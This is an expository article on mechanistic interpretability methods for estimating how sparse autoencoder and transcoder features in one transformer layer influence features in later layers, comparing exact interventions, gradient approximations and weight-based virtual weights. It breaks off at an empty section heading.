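# Estimating how features in one layer of a neural network influence features in another

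## What does it mean for a feature in one layer to influence a feature in another?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers often describe the activity inside a network with a dictionary of features. Each feature is a direction in the space of that activity, found by a training procedure, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a plural noun. A dictionary usually covers one layer, so it doesn't show how features in one layer influence features in the next. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate that influence, mostly for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

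### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then updates these vectors in a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "residual stream" for the vector being updated at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes by adding a vector to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

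Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads, and each head reads from the stream at one position and writes to it at another. An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing its vector through neurons with a nonlinear activation function. After the last block, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a vector that an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Layer 3's output can therefore reach layer 10 unchanged, and it can also affect layer 10 through what layers 4 to 9 compute from it.

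### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single neurons are rarely interpretable, since one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a different set of units. It takes the activation vector x at one layer and one position and rebuilds it from a small number of features. The first step is the encoder, which gives every feature i a score:

pᵢ = eᵢ · x + cᵢ

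Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector and cᵢ is a constant. An activation function turns the encoder scores into coefficients fᵢ, which are zero for every inactive feature. A ReLU keeps each positive score and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold specific to that feature, and a TopK rule keeps the k largest positive scores. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studies public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. These SAEs have 32,768 features and keep 16 at each position.

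The choice of rule affects how a coefficient responds to small changes. A coefficient rises gradually from zero under a ReLU, but under TopK it jumps from zero to about the size of the cutoff when the feature enters the selection.

The decoder then adds up the active features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where vᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, b is a constant vector and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE fails to rebuild. Training trades a small ε against a small number of active features. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, ε accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x. The later layers of the model read all of x, including this part, so ε can carry influence that no feature accounts for.

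Each feature thus has two vectors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats the pair as the feature. The encoder vector reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature is active, and the decoder vector is what the feature writes when it is active. An earlier feature can influence a later one if what it writes changes what the later encoder vector reads, either directly or after other layers have transformed it.

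A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but researchers train it to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE describes the activity at one point.

### Intervening on a feature

Two features in different layers may be active together only because both respond to the same word. To test whether the earlier feature influences the later one, a researcher first runs the model on an input and records the coefficients at both layers. The researcher then sets the earlier feature's coefficient to a new value, often zero, keeps the other coefficients and ε at that layer fixed, and runs the rest of the model again. The difference between the two runs at the later layer is the exact intervention effect.

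Setting fᵢ to zero amounts to subtracting fᵢvᵢ from the residual stream once, as Liu and Deng point out. ε needs to stay in place because, if the researcher passed on only the SAE's reconstruction, losing ε would also alter the later layers. The measured effect would then combine the effect of the feature with the effect of a poor reconstruction.

We can measure influence on the later feature through its encoder score or its coefficient. The encoder score responds to any change along the feature's encoder vector. The coefficient may not respond, because it stays zero if the score rises but remains below the TopK cutoff. A claim that one feature has no effect on another can therefore be true of the coefficient even when the encoder score changes.

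Zero is also not the only value a researcher can choose. Marks and colleagues give the example of two inputs, "The teacher" and "The teachers", together with a number m that captures which verb the model expects:

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

They run the model on "The teacher", but replace one internal activation a with the value a′ that it takes on "The teachers". The effect is the resulting change in m:

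Δ = m(with a set to a′) − m(unchanged)

A positive Δ means that the replacement moves the model towards "are". Researchers usually call this procedure activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the procedure's other names.

Zeroing and patching the same feature can have different effects. If a feature is active only on plural nouns, its coefficient on "The teacher" is already zero, so zeroing it changes nothing. Patching in its value from "The teachers" switches it on and may well change the verb the model predicts. The exact intervention effect is exact only in that it involves no approximation of the model. A feature has no single effect, because the effect depends on the input and the replacement value.

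### Direct and indirect effects

In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found early features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and later features that promote the matching verb form. Suppose a researcher switches on an early plural-noun feature while the model processes "The teacher", and the encoder score of a late plural-verb feature goes up. Part of the rise may be a direct effect of the early feature's decoder vector, which is still in the residual stream when the late feature's encoder reads it. Another part may be an indirect effect, in which an MLP layer in between responds to the plural-noun vector and writes another vector that the late feature's encoder also reads.

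In principle, a researcher can separate the direct effect of one feature on another from the indirect effects by also holding everything between the two features at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. If the layers in between can respond, the measured effect includes the indirect effects as well.

Marks and colleagues use "indirect effect", a term from Judea Pearl's work on causation, for the whole change in m that follows from patching one feature. Changing "teacher" to "teachers" affects the verb by many routes, and the indirect effect is the part of that effect that passes through the chosen feature. An early feature reaches the output through everything after it, so its indirect effect includes all the routes from the feature to the output.

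Whether an effect is direct or indirect depends on what counts as a step. In "The athlete that the managers like", the number of the subject is available at "athlete", but the model has to predict the verb several tokens later, and only attention connects the residual stream at one position to another. In the circuit that Marks and colleagues describe, attention carries the information to the end of the clause. A researcher who has a dictionary for the attention layer will count its features as intermediate steps, while one who doesn't may treat the attention head as part of the connection and call the same effect direct.

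### Why researchers estimate the effects

Measuring exact effects takes a lot of compute because every intervention needs its own run. If an SAE at each of the 6 layers of Pythia-70M has 16 active features per position, a 100-token prompt has up to 9,600 active coefficients, and zeroing them one at a time takes up to 9,600 runs. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) note in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the compute required grows with the number of components and the number of prompts.

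Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing the separate runs with a linear approximation. The idea is to compute the gradient of m with respect to each activation and multiply it by the change that the patch would make:

Δ̂ = ∇ₐm · (a′ − a)

Two forward passes give the values a and a′, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every activation in the model. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many activations are studied. Nanda's example is GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute as the approximation.

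For an SAE feature the formula becomes simpler still. The gradient of m with respect to a coefficient is the gradient with respect to x, projected onto the feature's decoder vector, so the estimated effect of changing fᵢ to fᵢ′ is

Δ̂ᵢ = (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)(∇ₓm · vᵢ)

To estimate how one feature influences another, a researcher replaces m with the later feature's encoder score. One backward pass then estimates the effect of every earlier feature on that target, but each additional target needs another pass. This saves less time than in Nanda's example, and over a short distance it can save none. Li timed 48 interventions at one position, which required rerunning only one block. On an NVIDIA A100, exact recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds, while a prediction from derivatives that also repeated the TopK selection took 10.3 milliseconds.

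A gradient describes the model at only one point, so the method can misestimate the effect of an intervention that moves the model some distance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If x is 2 and a researcher sets it to 0, the function falls by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. If x instead moves from 0 to 2, the gradient at the starting point is 1, so the estimate is 2, twice the true change.

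Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path between the two values. With N steps the estimate is

Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · (1/N) Σₖ ∇m(a + (k/N)(a′ − a)), with k running from 0 to N − 1

In the example, the gradient is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives the correct answer of 1. In general, when a single coefficient moves and the target varies continuously, the estimate approaches the exact effect as N grows. The coefficient of a TopK feature jumps at the cutoff, and averaging its gradients misses the jump. The encoder score is the easier target because it has no such jump of its own.

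Sundararajan and colleagues report that their method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. Marks and colleagues used 10 steps and treated features that do not depend on one another in parallel, so their computation grew with the number of steps and the depth of the model. If all these features move along the path together, however, their estimates are guaranteed only to add up to the effect of changing all of them at once. Moving one component at a time avoids this problem but takes much more computation. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that computing integrated gradients separately for each attention head takes about 25 GPU-days per task in a model with 8 billion parameters. An exact intervention needs only one forward pass per head, so estimating the effects this way takes more computation than measuring them exactly.

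### Two standards of accuracy

Researchers can check an estimate of influence against the exact effect of an intervention or against direct attribution. Direct attribution takes the derivative of the target with respect to the earlier feature through the model itself, without using a dictionary to replace the layers in between. When the target is a number computed from the model's output, this is called attribution patching.

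The second comparison has an advantage besides its cost. An estimate that passes through the dictionaries of several layers can go wrong because the dictionaries leave something out, or because the model is not linear over the distance of the intervention. Direct attribution shares the second fault but not the first, so a disagreement with it points to the dictionaries. The error against the exact effect is the sum of two gaps:

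estimate − exact effect = (estimate − direct attribution) + (direct attribution − exact effect)

Agreement with direct attribution makes the first gap small but does not change the second. In the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), an estimate of zero at x = 2 matches direct attribution exactly but misses the whole effect.

In real models the second gap can be large. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the two scores for connections between model components and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with attribution patching giving about twice the true effect on average. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the error was about 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. These figures do not carry over directly to zeroing a single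 SAE feature, because they concern units such as attention heads and many of the tasks replaced a token with a random one.

Zhang and Wang also attribute the error to the curvature of m. The leading term of the error is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. This term grows with the square of the intervention's size. Most of the curvature arises in the layers after the patched component. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with that of the whole network, and correcting for the activation function's curvature made the estimates worse. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the feature alone whether the gradient will give a poor estimate.

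Some of the errors hide important components altogether. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways this happens. Saturated attention has a gradient close to zero, and positive and negative effects can cancel in the gradient. Estimates can also be close for most components and badly wrong for a few. In an example on GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

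## Can influence be read from the dictionaries' weights alone?

Exact interventions and gradients both need a particular input. A researcher who has a dictionary for each of two layers can also compare the dictionaries' feature vectors directly, without running the model. One matrix multiplication scores every pair of features. Two dictionaries of 16,000 features each give 256 million pairs, too many to test by intervention. However, these scores leave out whatever varies between inputs, and some of them do not measure influence at all.

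In the formulas below, i is a feature in the earlier layer and j is a feature in the later one. As before, e is an encoder vector, v a decoder vector, f a coefficient and p an encoder score.

### Comparing decoder vectors

The crudest score is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors:

cos(i, j) = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

It is 1 if the two features write in the same direction and 0 if their directions are perpendicular. Researchers first wanted such scores in order to find out whether a feature persists from one layer to the next. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, correlated the activity of features in different layers, which means running the model on a lot of text. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, needed only the weights. They looked for the one-to-one pairing π between two dictionaries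 that minimises the total squared distance between paired decoder vectors:

Σⱼ ‖vⱼ − v_π(j)‖²

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, drop the one-to-one requirement. They match each later feature to the earlier feature with the highest cosine similarity, so several later features can share a match. For a feature in the residual stream after a layer, they look for matches in the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. A close match only in the earlier residual stream suggests that the layer passed the feature on. If the only close match is in the MLP output, the MLP probably created the feature. Linking the matches layer by layer gives a "flow graph" of where a feature came from.

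One of their graphs traces a particle-physics feature in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. At layer 7 it contains a feature for particle-physics measurements. This feature has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and classification, but only 0.3 with its best match in the preceding residual stream, a feature about dark matter detection. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the MLP added a new meaning to an existing feature at this layer.

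They also tested the matches by removing a matched feature's contribution at layers 6, 12 and 18 and recording whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so the cosine carries information about causes, but it also misses a lot. In most cases the later feature switched off only after they removed all of its active matches, and the largest group of features had no active match.

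These gaps are unsurprising, because the cosine compares what two features write. Two features can write in similar directions without either affecting the other, if two attention layers each copied the same information from an earlier word. The formula is also symmetric in i and j, although influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones.

### Comparing a decoder vector with an encoder vector

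Since an earlier feature acts on a later one through what the later encoder reads, the natural score is the product of the earlier decoder vector and the later encoder vector:

Wⱼᵢ = eⱼ · vᵢ

This is the simplest virtual weight, a factor that turns a change in an earlier coefficient into a predicted change in a later encoder score:

Δpⱼ = Wⱼᵢ Δfᵢ

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, with vᵢ = (1, 0), vⱼ = (0, 1) and eⱼ = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the decoder vectors is 0, yet each unit of fᵢ raises pⱼ by 0.6. The two scores agree more closely when each feature's encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions, as Liu and Deng found for the SAEs released with Gemma 2.

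Laptev and colleagues trace the use of this product to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), who applied it to transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. If the later dictionary reads the residual stream without rescaling it, the product gives the direct effect at a single token position exactly. It treats the layers in between as if they passed vᵢ along unchanged, so it leaves out indirect effects and effects that attention carries to other positions, and it predicts the encoder score rather than the coefficient.

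### A test of decoder similarity

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the cosine so far, in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They studied layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using three TopK SAEs they trained themselves. The SAEs cover the residual stream after layer 7, the output of layer 8's MLP, and the residual stream after layer 8. They call the features of these SAEs state, update and target features, respectively, and look for triples in which a state feature s and an update feature u together predict a target feature t.

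Running the model on 20 million tokens gave them about 199 million candidate triples. They kept the 262,735 in which the features were active together often enough, and scored each one by

(E[fₜ | s, u] − E[fₜ | s] − E[fₜ | u] + E[fₜ]) / std(fₜ)

Here E[fₜ | s, u] is the target's average coefficient at positions where both s and u are active, and std(fₜ) is the standard deviation of the target's coefficient. The score is high if the target is more active when s and u occur together than expected from their separate averages.

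Since this is still a correlation, they followed it with an intervention. At positions where s and u are both active, they subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP output, encoded the resulting residual stream again, and measured the change in the target:

A = (E[fₜ | s, u] − E[f̃ₜ | s, u]) / std(fₜ)

where f̃ₜ is the target's coefficient after the subtraction. They counted an effect as strong if A was at least 2 in either direction. For each triple they also computed the cosine between the state and target decoder vectors and the cosine between the update and target decoder vectors. They then ran a smaller check on layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B with SAEs released by Google.

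| Droste and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layer 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 (all that passed the filter) | 30,000 (the highest-ranked of 231,198) |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

A researcher who looked only for high cosines in Pythia would therefore miss most of the strong effects. Still, of the 3,211 Pythia triples whose update and target features had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had strong effects, compared with 14.5% of all the triples tested. In these strong cases, which make up about 6% of all strong effects, the MLP probably writes the target feature more or less directly.

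The update–target cosine did better in Gemma. Picking 30,000 triples by this cosine alone would have found 68.2% of the strong effects in Droste and colleagues' sample, compared with 13.8% for the state–target cosine. They tested only the top-ranked triples in this model, so these figures don't measure how many strong effects the update–target cosine would miss overall. The two runs also differ in model, layer and SAE, and any of these could explain the gap between 88.0% and 53.6%.

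The Pythia experiment removes only the update feature, so it does not test whether the state feature affects the target. It also does not compare positions where the state feature is active with positions where it isn't, so it cannot show whether the update feature's effect depends on the state feature. In a separate experiment, Droste and colleagues removed state features and measured the update features. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 3,765 (91.9%) showed a strong effect. State features can thus influence what the MLP writes, at least in pairs selected for their high rank.

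"Strong" also has an unusual meaning here, because a change in a feature's coefficient is measured in standard deviations of that coefficient over all tokens. This makes features with different scales comparable, but it means that a small change in a rare feature can count as strong. For example, if a feature has a coefficient of 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 0.03, so a drop of just over 6% in its coefficient counts as two standard deviations.

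The most important limitation is that Droste and colleagues compared their results only with decoder cosines. The model adds the MLP output of layer 8 directly to the residual stream, with no layer in between. Subtracting fᵤvᵤ from the MLP output therefore lowers the target's encoder score by exactly fᵤ(eₜ · vᵤ), provided that the SAE does not rescale its input. In this experiment the encoder–decoder product would have predicted every change in encoder score correctly, and only the TopK selection could have made the coefficient differ from the score. The results are evidence against comparing decoder vectors with each other, but they do not show how well other weight-based scores would do.

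### Fitting a map between the layers

The encoder–decoder product is less reliable when the model has time to transform vᵢ before the later encoder reads it. One response is to fit a linear map that describes, on average, what the layers in between do. In *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), the map predicts the later activation vector x′ from the earlier one x:

x′ ≈ Ax + c

Poduval and colleagues choose the matrix A and the constant vector c by least squares on 500,000 tokens, with a penalty that keeps the entries of A small. Under this map, writing vᵢ at the earlier layer changes the later activation by Avᵢ, which suggests the estimate

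Ŵⱼᵢ = eⱼ · Avᵢ

If A is the identity, this is the encoder–decoder product again.

Poduval and colleagues built the map for another purpose. They subtract its prediction from the later activation and train the later SAE on the remainder:

r = x′ − (Ax + c)

An ordinary SAE uses many of its features for information that earlier layers have already written, whereas one trained on r can use more of them for what is new. In Pythia-1.4B, these "residualized" SAEs reconstructed 78.0–86.4% of the variance in the activations, compared with 82.3–90.2% for ordinary SAEs. However, when each SAE received the original activations, replacing four layers' activations with reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions less with residualized SAEs than with ordinary ones. In Gemma-2-9B, residualized SAEs also did better when each SAE received activations that the earlier replacements had already altered,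 increasing the model's loss by 0.74–1.09, compared with 1.59–2.37 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better under this harder condition when few features could be active, and they were usually better for removing a spurious attribute without damaging the useful signal.

A linear map evidently captures much of what passes from one layer to the next. These experiments do not test whether eⱼ · Avᵢ predicts the effect of a single feature, and there is a reason to doubt that it does. Least squares fits A to how activations vary together in ordinary text. Suppose two earlier features always appear together with equal coefficients, and a later layer responds to only one of them. The data cannot show which one matters, so if their decoder vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, the penalty on large entries in A splits the effect evenly between them. The estimate then assigns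 half of the effect to the irrelevant feature, although zeroing that feature would change nothing.

*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on single features, though it measures their effect on the model's output instead of on later features. Lee and colleagues amplified one SAE feature at a time while the model continued 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. Each method had to predict those 25 tokens. In GPT-2 Small, multiplying the decoder vector directly by the model's output matrix predicted 12.6% of them on average. Tuned Lens, which first passes the decoder vector through a fitted affine map, predicted 12.0%. Tuned Lens also scored slightly lower than direct multiplication in the three other models tested, although the differences were within the margin of error. Lee and colleagues'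 explanation is that the map was fitted to whole activation vectors, which combine many features, and does not carry over to a single feature's vector.

### Using the model's own weights

Instead of fitting a map to data, a researcher can multiply a feature's vectors by the weight matrices that the model itself applies. Liu and Deng do this at both ends of the network. To find the input tokens that a feature responds to, they multiply its encoder vector by each token's embedding, the vector with which the token enters the residual stream. For the output tokens that it promotes, they normalise the decoder vector and multiply it by the unembedding matrix U, which converts the residual stream into a score for each token:

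input scores: E eᵢ

output scores: Uᵀ Norm(vᵢ)

Each row of E is one token's embedding. The second formula is often called the logit lens. Like the encoder–decoder product, it covers only the direct path.

They also look at how features steer attention in the next layer. An attention head decides how much one position draws from another by comparing a query vector from the first position with a key vector from the second. Both are linear functions of the normalised residual stream, so each feature contributes to them. For features a and b in the same dictionary, the contribution to the attention score is

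s(a, b) = (Norm(vₐ)W_Q) · (Norm(v_b)W_K) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices and d is the length of the query vector. If s(a, b) is large, a position where a is active tends to draw information from positions where b is active. Neither the decoder cosine nor the encoder–decoder product can detect this kind of influence, since both compare features at a single position.

Liu and Deng used these scores to choose features that should have unusually strong effects on a particular head, then zeroed them on the prompts where they were most active. For comparison, they zeroed other features that were at the same positions and had decoder vectors of matching length. Removing a feature chosen for its queries changed the targeted attention weights far more than removing its comparison feature. The median ratio of the two changes ranged from 43 to 2,161 across the conditions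 tested, and from 9 to 37 for features chosen for their keys. The predictions about output tokens were also borne out. Removing a feature with a coherent group of output tokens changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

These effects are large for predictions made without any input, but Liu and Deng selected extreme cases and tested them on the prompts most favourable to them. Their results show that weights can identify some features with strong effects on attention or output. The experiments removed single features and measured attention as a whole, so we cannot infer from them how accurate s(a, b) is for an ordinary pair. The formula also normalises each decoder vector separately, while the model normalises the entire residual stream.

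The output scores are less informative about early features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features with a coherent group of output tokens rises from near zero in the first layers to more than half in the last. An early feature can still have indirect effects on the output, and Lee and colleagues designed Query Lens to include them. Their output scores for a feature are

Uᵀ [∏ₖ (I + Jₖ)] vᵢ

where k runs over the later attention and MLP layers, I is the identity matrix, and Jₖ is the derivative of what layer k adds to the stream with respect to what it reads. With two later layers, the product expands to

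(I + J₂)(I + J₁)vᵢ = vᵢ + J₁vᵢ + J₂vᵢ + J₂J₁vᵢ

The first term is the direct effect, which the logit lens also captures. The next two terms each describe one layer's response to the feature, and the last describes the second layer's response to the first layer's response. The derivatives depend on the activations, so Lee and colleagues evaluate them on a reference input, which makes Query Lens a borderline weight-based method.

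The indirect terms helped in all four models. On the test with 25 tokens, they raised the average score from 12.6% to 15.2% in GPT-2 Small and from 6.1% to 10.6% in Gemma-3-270M, with smaller gains in Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3-1.7B. A version that works backwards from the encoder vector to the input did better, identifying 39.3% of the tokens on which features were most active in GPT-2 Small, compared with 7.8% without the indirect terms. The improvement was largest for features separated by more layers from the input or output being predicted. The scores are still modest, since 15.2% is about four tokens out of 25. This may be partly because a feature's effects differ between inputs. When Lee and colleagues instead reran the model with the feature set to a new value and measured the change in token scores, the result was at most 13.6% in GPT-2 Small.

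A purely weight-based estimate would be more promising if each layer responded to features in a fixed way. Lee and colleagues explored this in GPT-2 Small by fitting a linear map for each of the 66 pairs of layers, from the decoder vectors of 1,000 features to the later layer's responses. They restricted each map to 64 dimensions, out of 768 in the residual stream. Maps to the same later layer overlapped much more than maps to different layers, so they concluded that each layer reads features through its own small subspace. However, they define overlap between the maps' column spaces, which contain the responses a layer writes, whereas the directions it reads lie in the row spaces. The result fits their hypothesis, but we would expect the same pattern if each layer wrote its responses into its own part of the residual stream.

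### Interference

Even when the encoder–decoder product is exact, a list of a feature's largest virtual weights can be misleading. A residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a dictionary has features, so the features' vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and most pairs have some weight between them. Researchers call the unwanted part of these weights interference.

The SAEs that Droste and colleagues trained have 33,024 features in a 768-dimensional stream. If all the encoder and decoder vectors had length 1 and pointed in random directions, a typical virtual weight would be about 0.04 in size. But with so many earlier features, each later feature would have nearly 200 weights above 0.1 by chance, the largest around 0.15. A real connection with a weight of 0.1 would be impossible to distinguish from these by its weight alone.

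Such an accident has no effect if the two features never occur together. Suppose a feature for indentation in Python code has a large virtual weight to a feature for French recipes. On Python code, the weight raises the recipe feature's encoder score, but the score starts so far below the threshold that the feature stays inactive. On recipes, the indentation feature's coefficient is zero, so the weight contributes nothing. Training the dictionaries does little to remove such a weight because the weight never affects a reconstruction.

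Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) met this problem at Anthropic when they tried to describe a model's circuits without reference to any prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* they use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, so the virtual weight adds up all the decoder vectors that reach the target:

Vⱼᵢ = Σₗ vᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ · eⱼ

where l runs over the layers that feature i writes to before feature j reads. They call the resulting weights "global" because they are the same for every input. Taken at face value, these weights were often harder to interpret than the connections computed for a single prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to interference.

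One remedy is to weight each connection by how often the model uses it. The expected residual attribution is the average contribution that feature i makes to feature j through the residual stream, counting only positions where j is active:

ERAⱼᵢ = Vⱼᵢ · E[fᵢ · 1(fⱼ > 0)]

The term 1(fⱼ > 0) is 1 if feature j is active and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over the tokens of a large body of text. Suppose one earlier feature has a virtual weight of 0.5 to feature j, but the two are active together on one token in a million. Another has a weight of 0.1 and is active together with feature j on one token in a thousand. If both earlier features have a coefficient of 2 on those tokens, their expected attributions are 0.000001 and 0.0002. The second connection has a fifth of the weight but now ranks higher, because its expected attribution is 200 times larger.

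A variant gives more importance to positions where the later feature is strongly active, because weak activations are often harder to interpret:

TWERAⱼᵢ = Vⱼᵢ · E[fᵢfⱼ] / E[fⱼ]

Both formulas set a connection to zero if the two features are never active together, which deals with the Python and recipe example. But they no longer use weights alone, since the averages come from running the model on text, and the choice of text affects the ranking. Like correlations, they can give a high score to two features that often respond to the same words, even if the virtual weight between them is tiny. They also score inhibition too low, because a feature that reliably switches another one off will rarely be active at the same time, so the average leaves out the positions where the inhibition succeeded.

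Another way to reduce interference is to study only the features that matter for one kind of task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b between 0 and 99, and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the large virtual weights among these features made sense. Features that detect one of the two numbers connect to features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Those connect to features for the sum, and the entry for 6 and 9 directly promotes answers ending in 5. The restriction works because it removes features that never take part in addition, whose weights are mostly interference here. However, the remaining weights describe the model only on addition problems, and cover only the part of its computation that travels directly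 through the residual stream.

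## How is influence computed for a particular input?

For a single input, a researcher can differentiate through the layers between the two features. The derivatives describe how the later activation would respond to a small change in the earlier one at that position in the text. The encoder–decoder product, by contrast, leaves out what the layers in between compute, and a fitted map replaces them with an average over many inputs.

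### The encoder–Jacobian–decoder product

Let x be the residual stream at the earlier layer and x′ the residual stream at the later layer, both at the same token position. The layers between them compute a function F, so x′ = F(x). We measure how an earlier feature's coefficient fᵢ affects a later feature's encoder score pⱼ by the derivative ∂pⱼ/∂fᵢ, which the chain rule expresses as a product of three derivatives.

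We start with the earlier decoder. Since x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε, raising fᵢ while keeping the other coefficients and ε fixed moves x along the feature's decoder vector:

∂x/∂fᵢ = vᵢ

The layers in between turn this movement of x into a movement of x′. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of x′ with respect to x, so a small step along vᵢ in x becomes a step along Jvᵢ in x′. The later encoder then computes pⱼ = eⱼ · x′ + cⱼ, which means that a step in x′ changes the score by the dot product of the step with eⱼ. Together, these give

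Wⱼᵢ = ∂pⱼ/∂fᵢ = eⱼ · Jvᵢ

If the later encoder vectors are the rows of a matrix E and the earlier decoder vectors are the columns of a matrix D, one formula covers every pair of features:

W = E J D

Each entry of W is a virtual weight, which we multiply by Δfᵢ to predict the change in pⱼ, as before. But J now depends on the input, so the virtual weight does too. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the encoder–decoder product again, and replacing it with a fitted matrix A gives the estimate eⱼ · Avᵢ.

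A transformer block adds its output to the stream, so its Jacobian has the form I + B, where B is the derivative of what the block adds. The formula therefore splits into two terms:

W = ED + EBD

The first term is the direct effect, and the second is the effect that passes through the block's attention and MLP layers.

For the Pythia-70M SAEs that Li studies, W has more than a billion entries at every position. However, zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing, so predicting the effects of removing features requires only the columns of the 16 active ones.

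### A worked example

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the block contains a single neuron:

F(x) = x + (0, 2) ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The neuron is on when x₁ + x₂ is positive, and adds twice its activation to the second coordinate. The earlier feature has decoder vector vᵢ = (1, 0) and coefficient 1. The later feature has encoder vector eⱼ = (0.5, 0.5) and no constant. The encoder–decoder product is 0.5 for every input.

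At x = (1, 0.5) the neuron is on. Raising x₁ by a small amount raises the first coordinate of x′ by the same amount and the second coordinate by twice as much, so Jvᵢ = (1, 2). The virtual weight is

Wⱼᵢ = (0.5, 0.5) · (1, 2) = 1.5

The direct effect contributes 0.5 of the predicted influence of 1.5, and the neuron contributes 1. To remove the feature, we subtract (1, 0) from x, which leaves (0, 0.5). The block's output changes from (1, 3.5) to (0, 1.5), and the encoder score falls from 2.25 to 0.75, exactly the predicted change of −1.5.

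At x = (1, −0.5) the neuron is still on, so the virtual weight is 1.5 and the predicted change is again −1.5. But removing the feature now leaves (0, −0.5), which switches the neuron off. The encoder score falls from 0.75 to −0.25, a change of only −1.0. The prediction is too large because the derivative implies a fall of 1 in the neuron's activation, which actually falls only from 0.5 to 0.

| Input x | Neuron before and after removal | Virtual weight | Predicted change | True change |
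|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | on, on | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | on, off | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| (1, −1.5) | off, off | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last input shows that the same pair of features can have different virtual weights in different contexts. The neuron is off throughout, so only the direct effect remains.

This example also shows why we should take the derivative at the true activation. Suppose the SAE reconstructs (1, −1.5) as (1, 0), so ε = (0, −1.5). The neuron is on at the reconstruction, so a virtual weight computed there would be 1.5, three times the correct value.

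Integrated gradients would correct the error at (1, −0.5). The derivative is 1.5 on the first half of the path and 0.5 on the second half, so its average is 1.0, the correct value.

### Forward and backward derivatives

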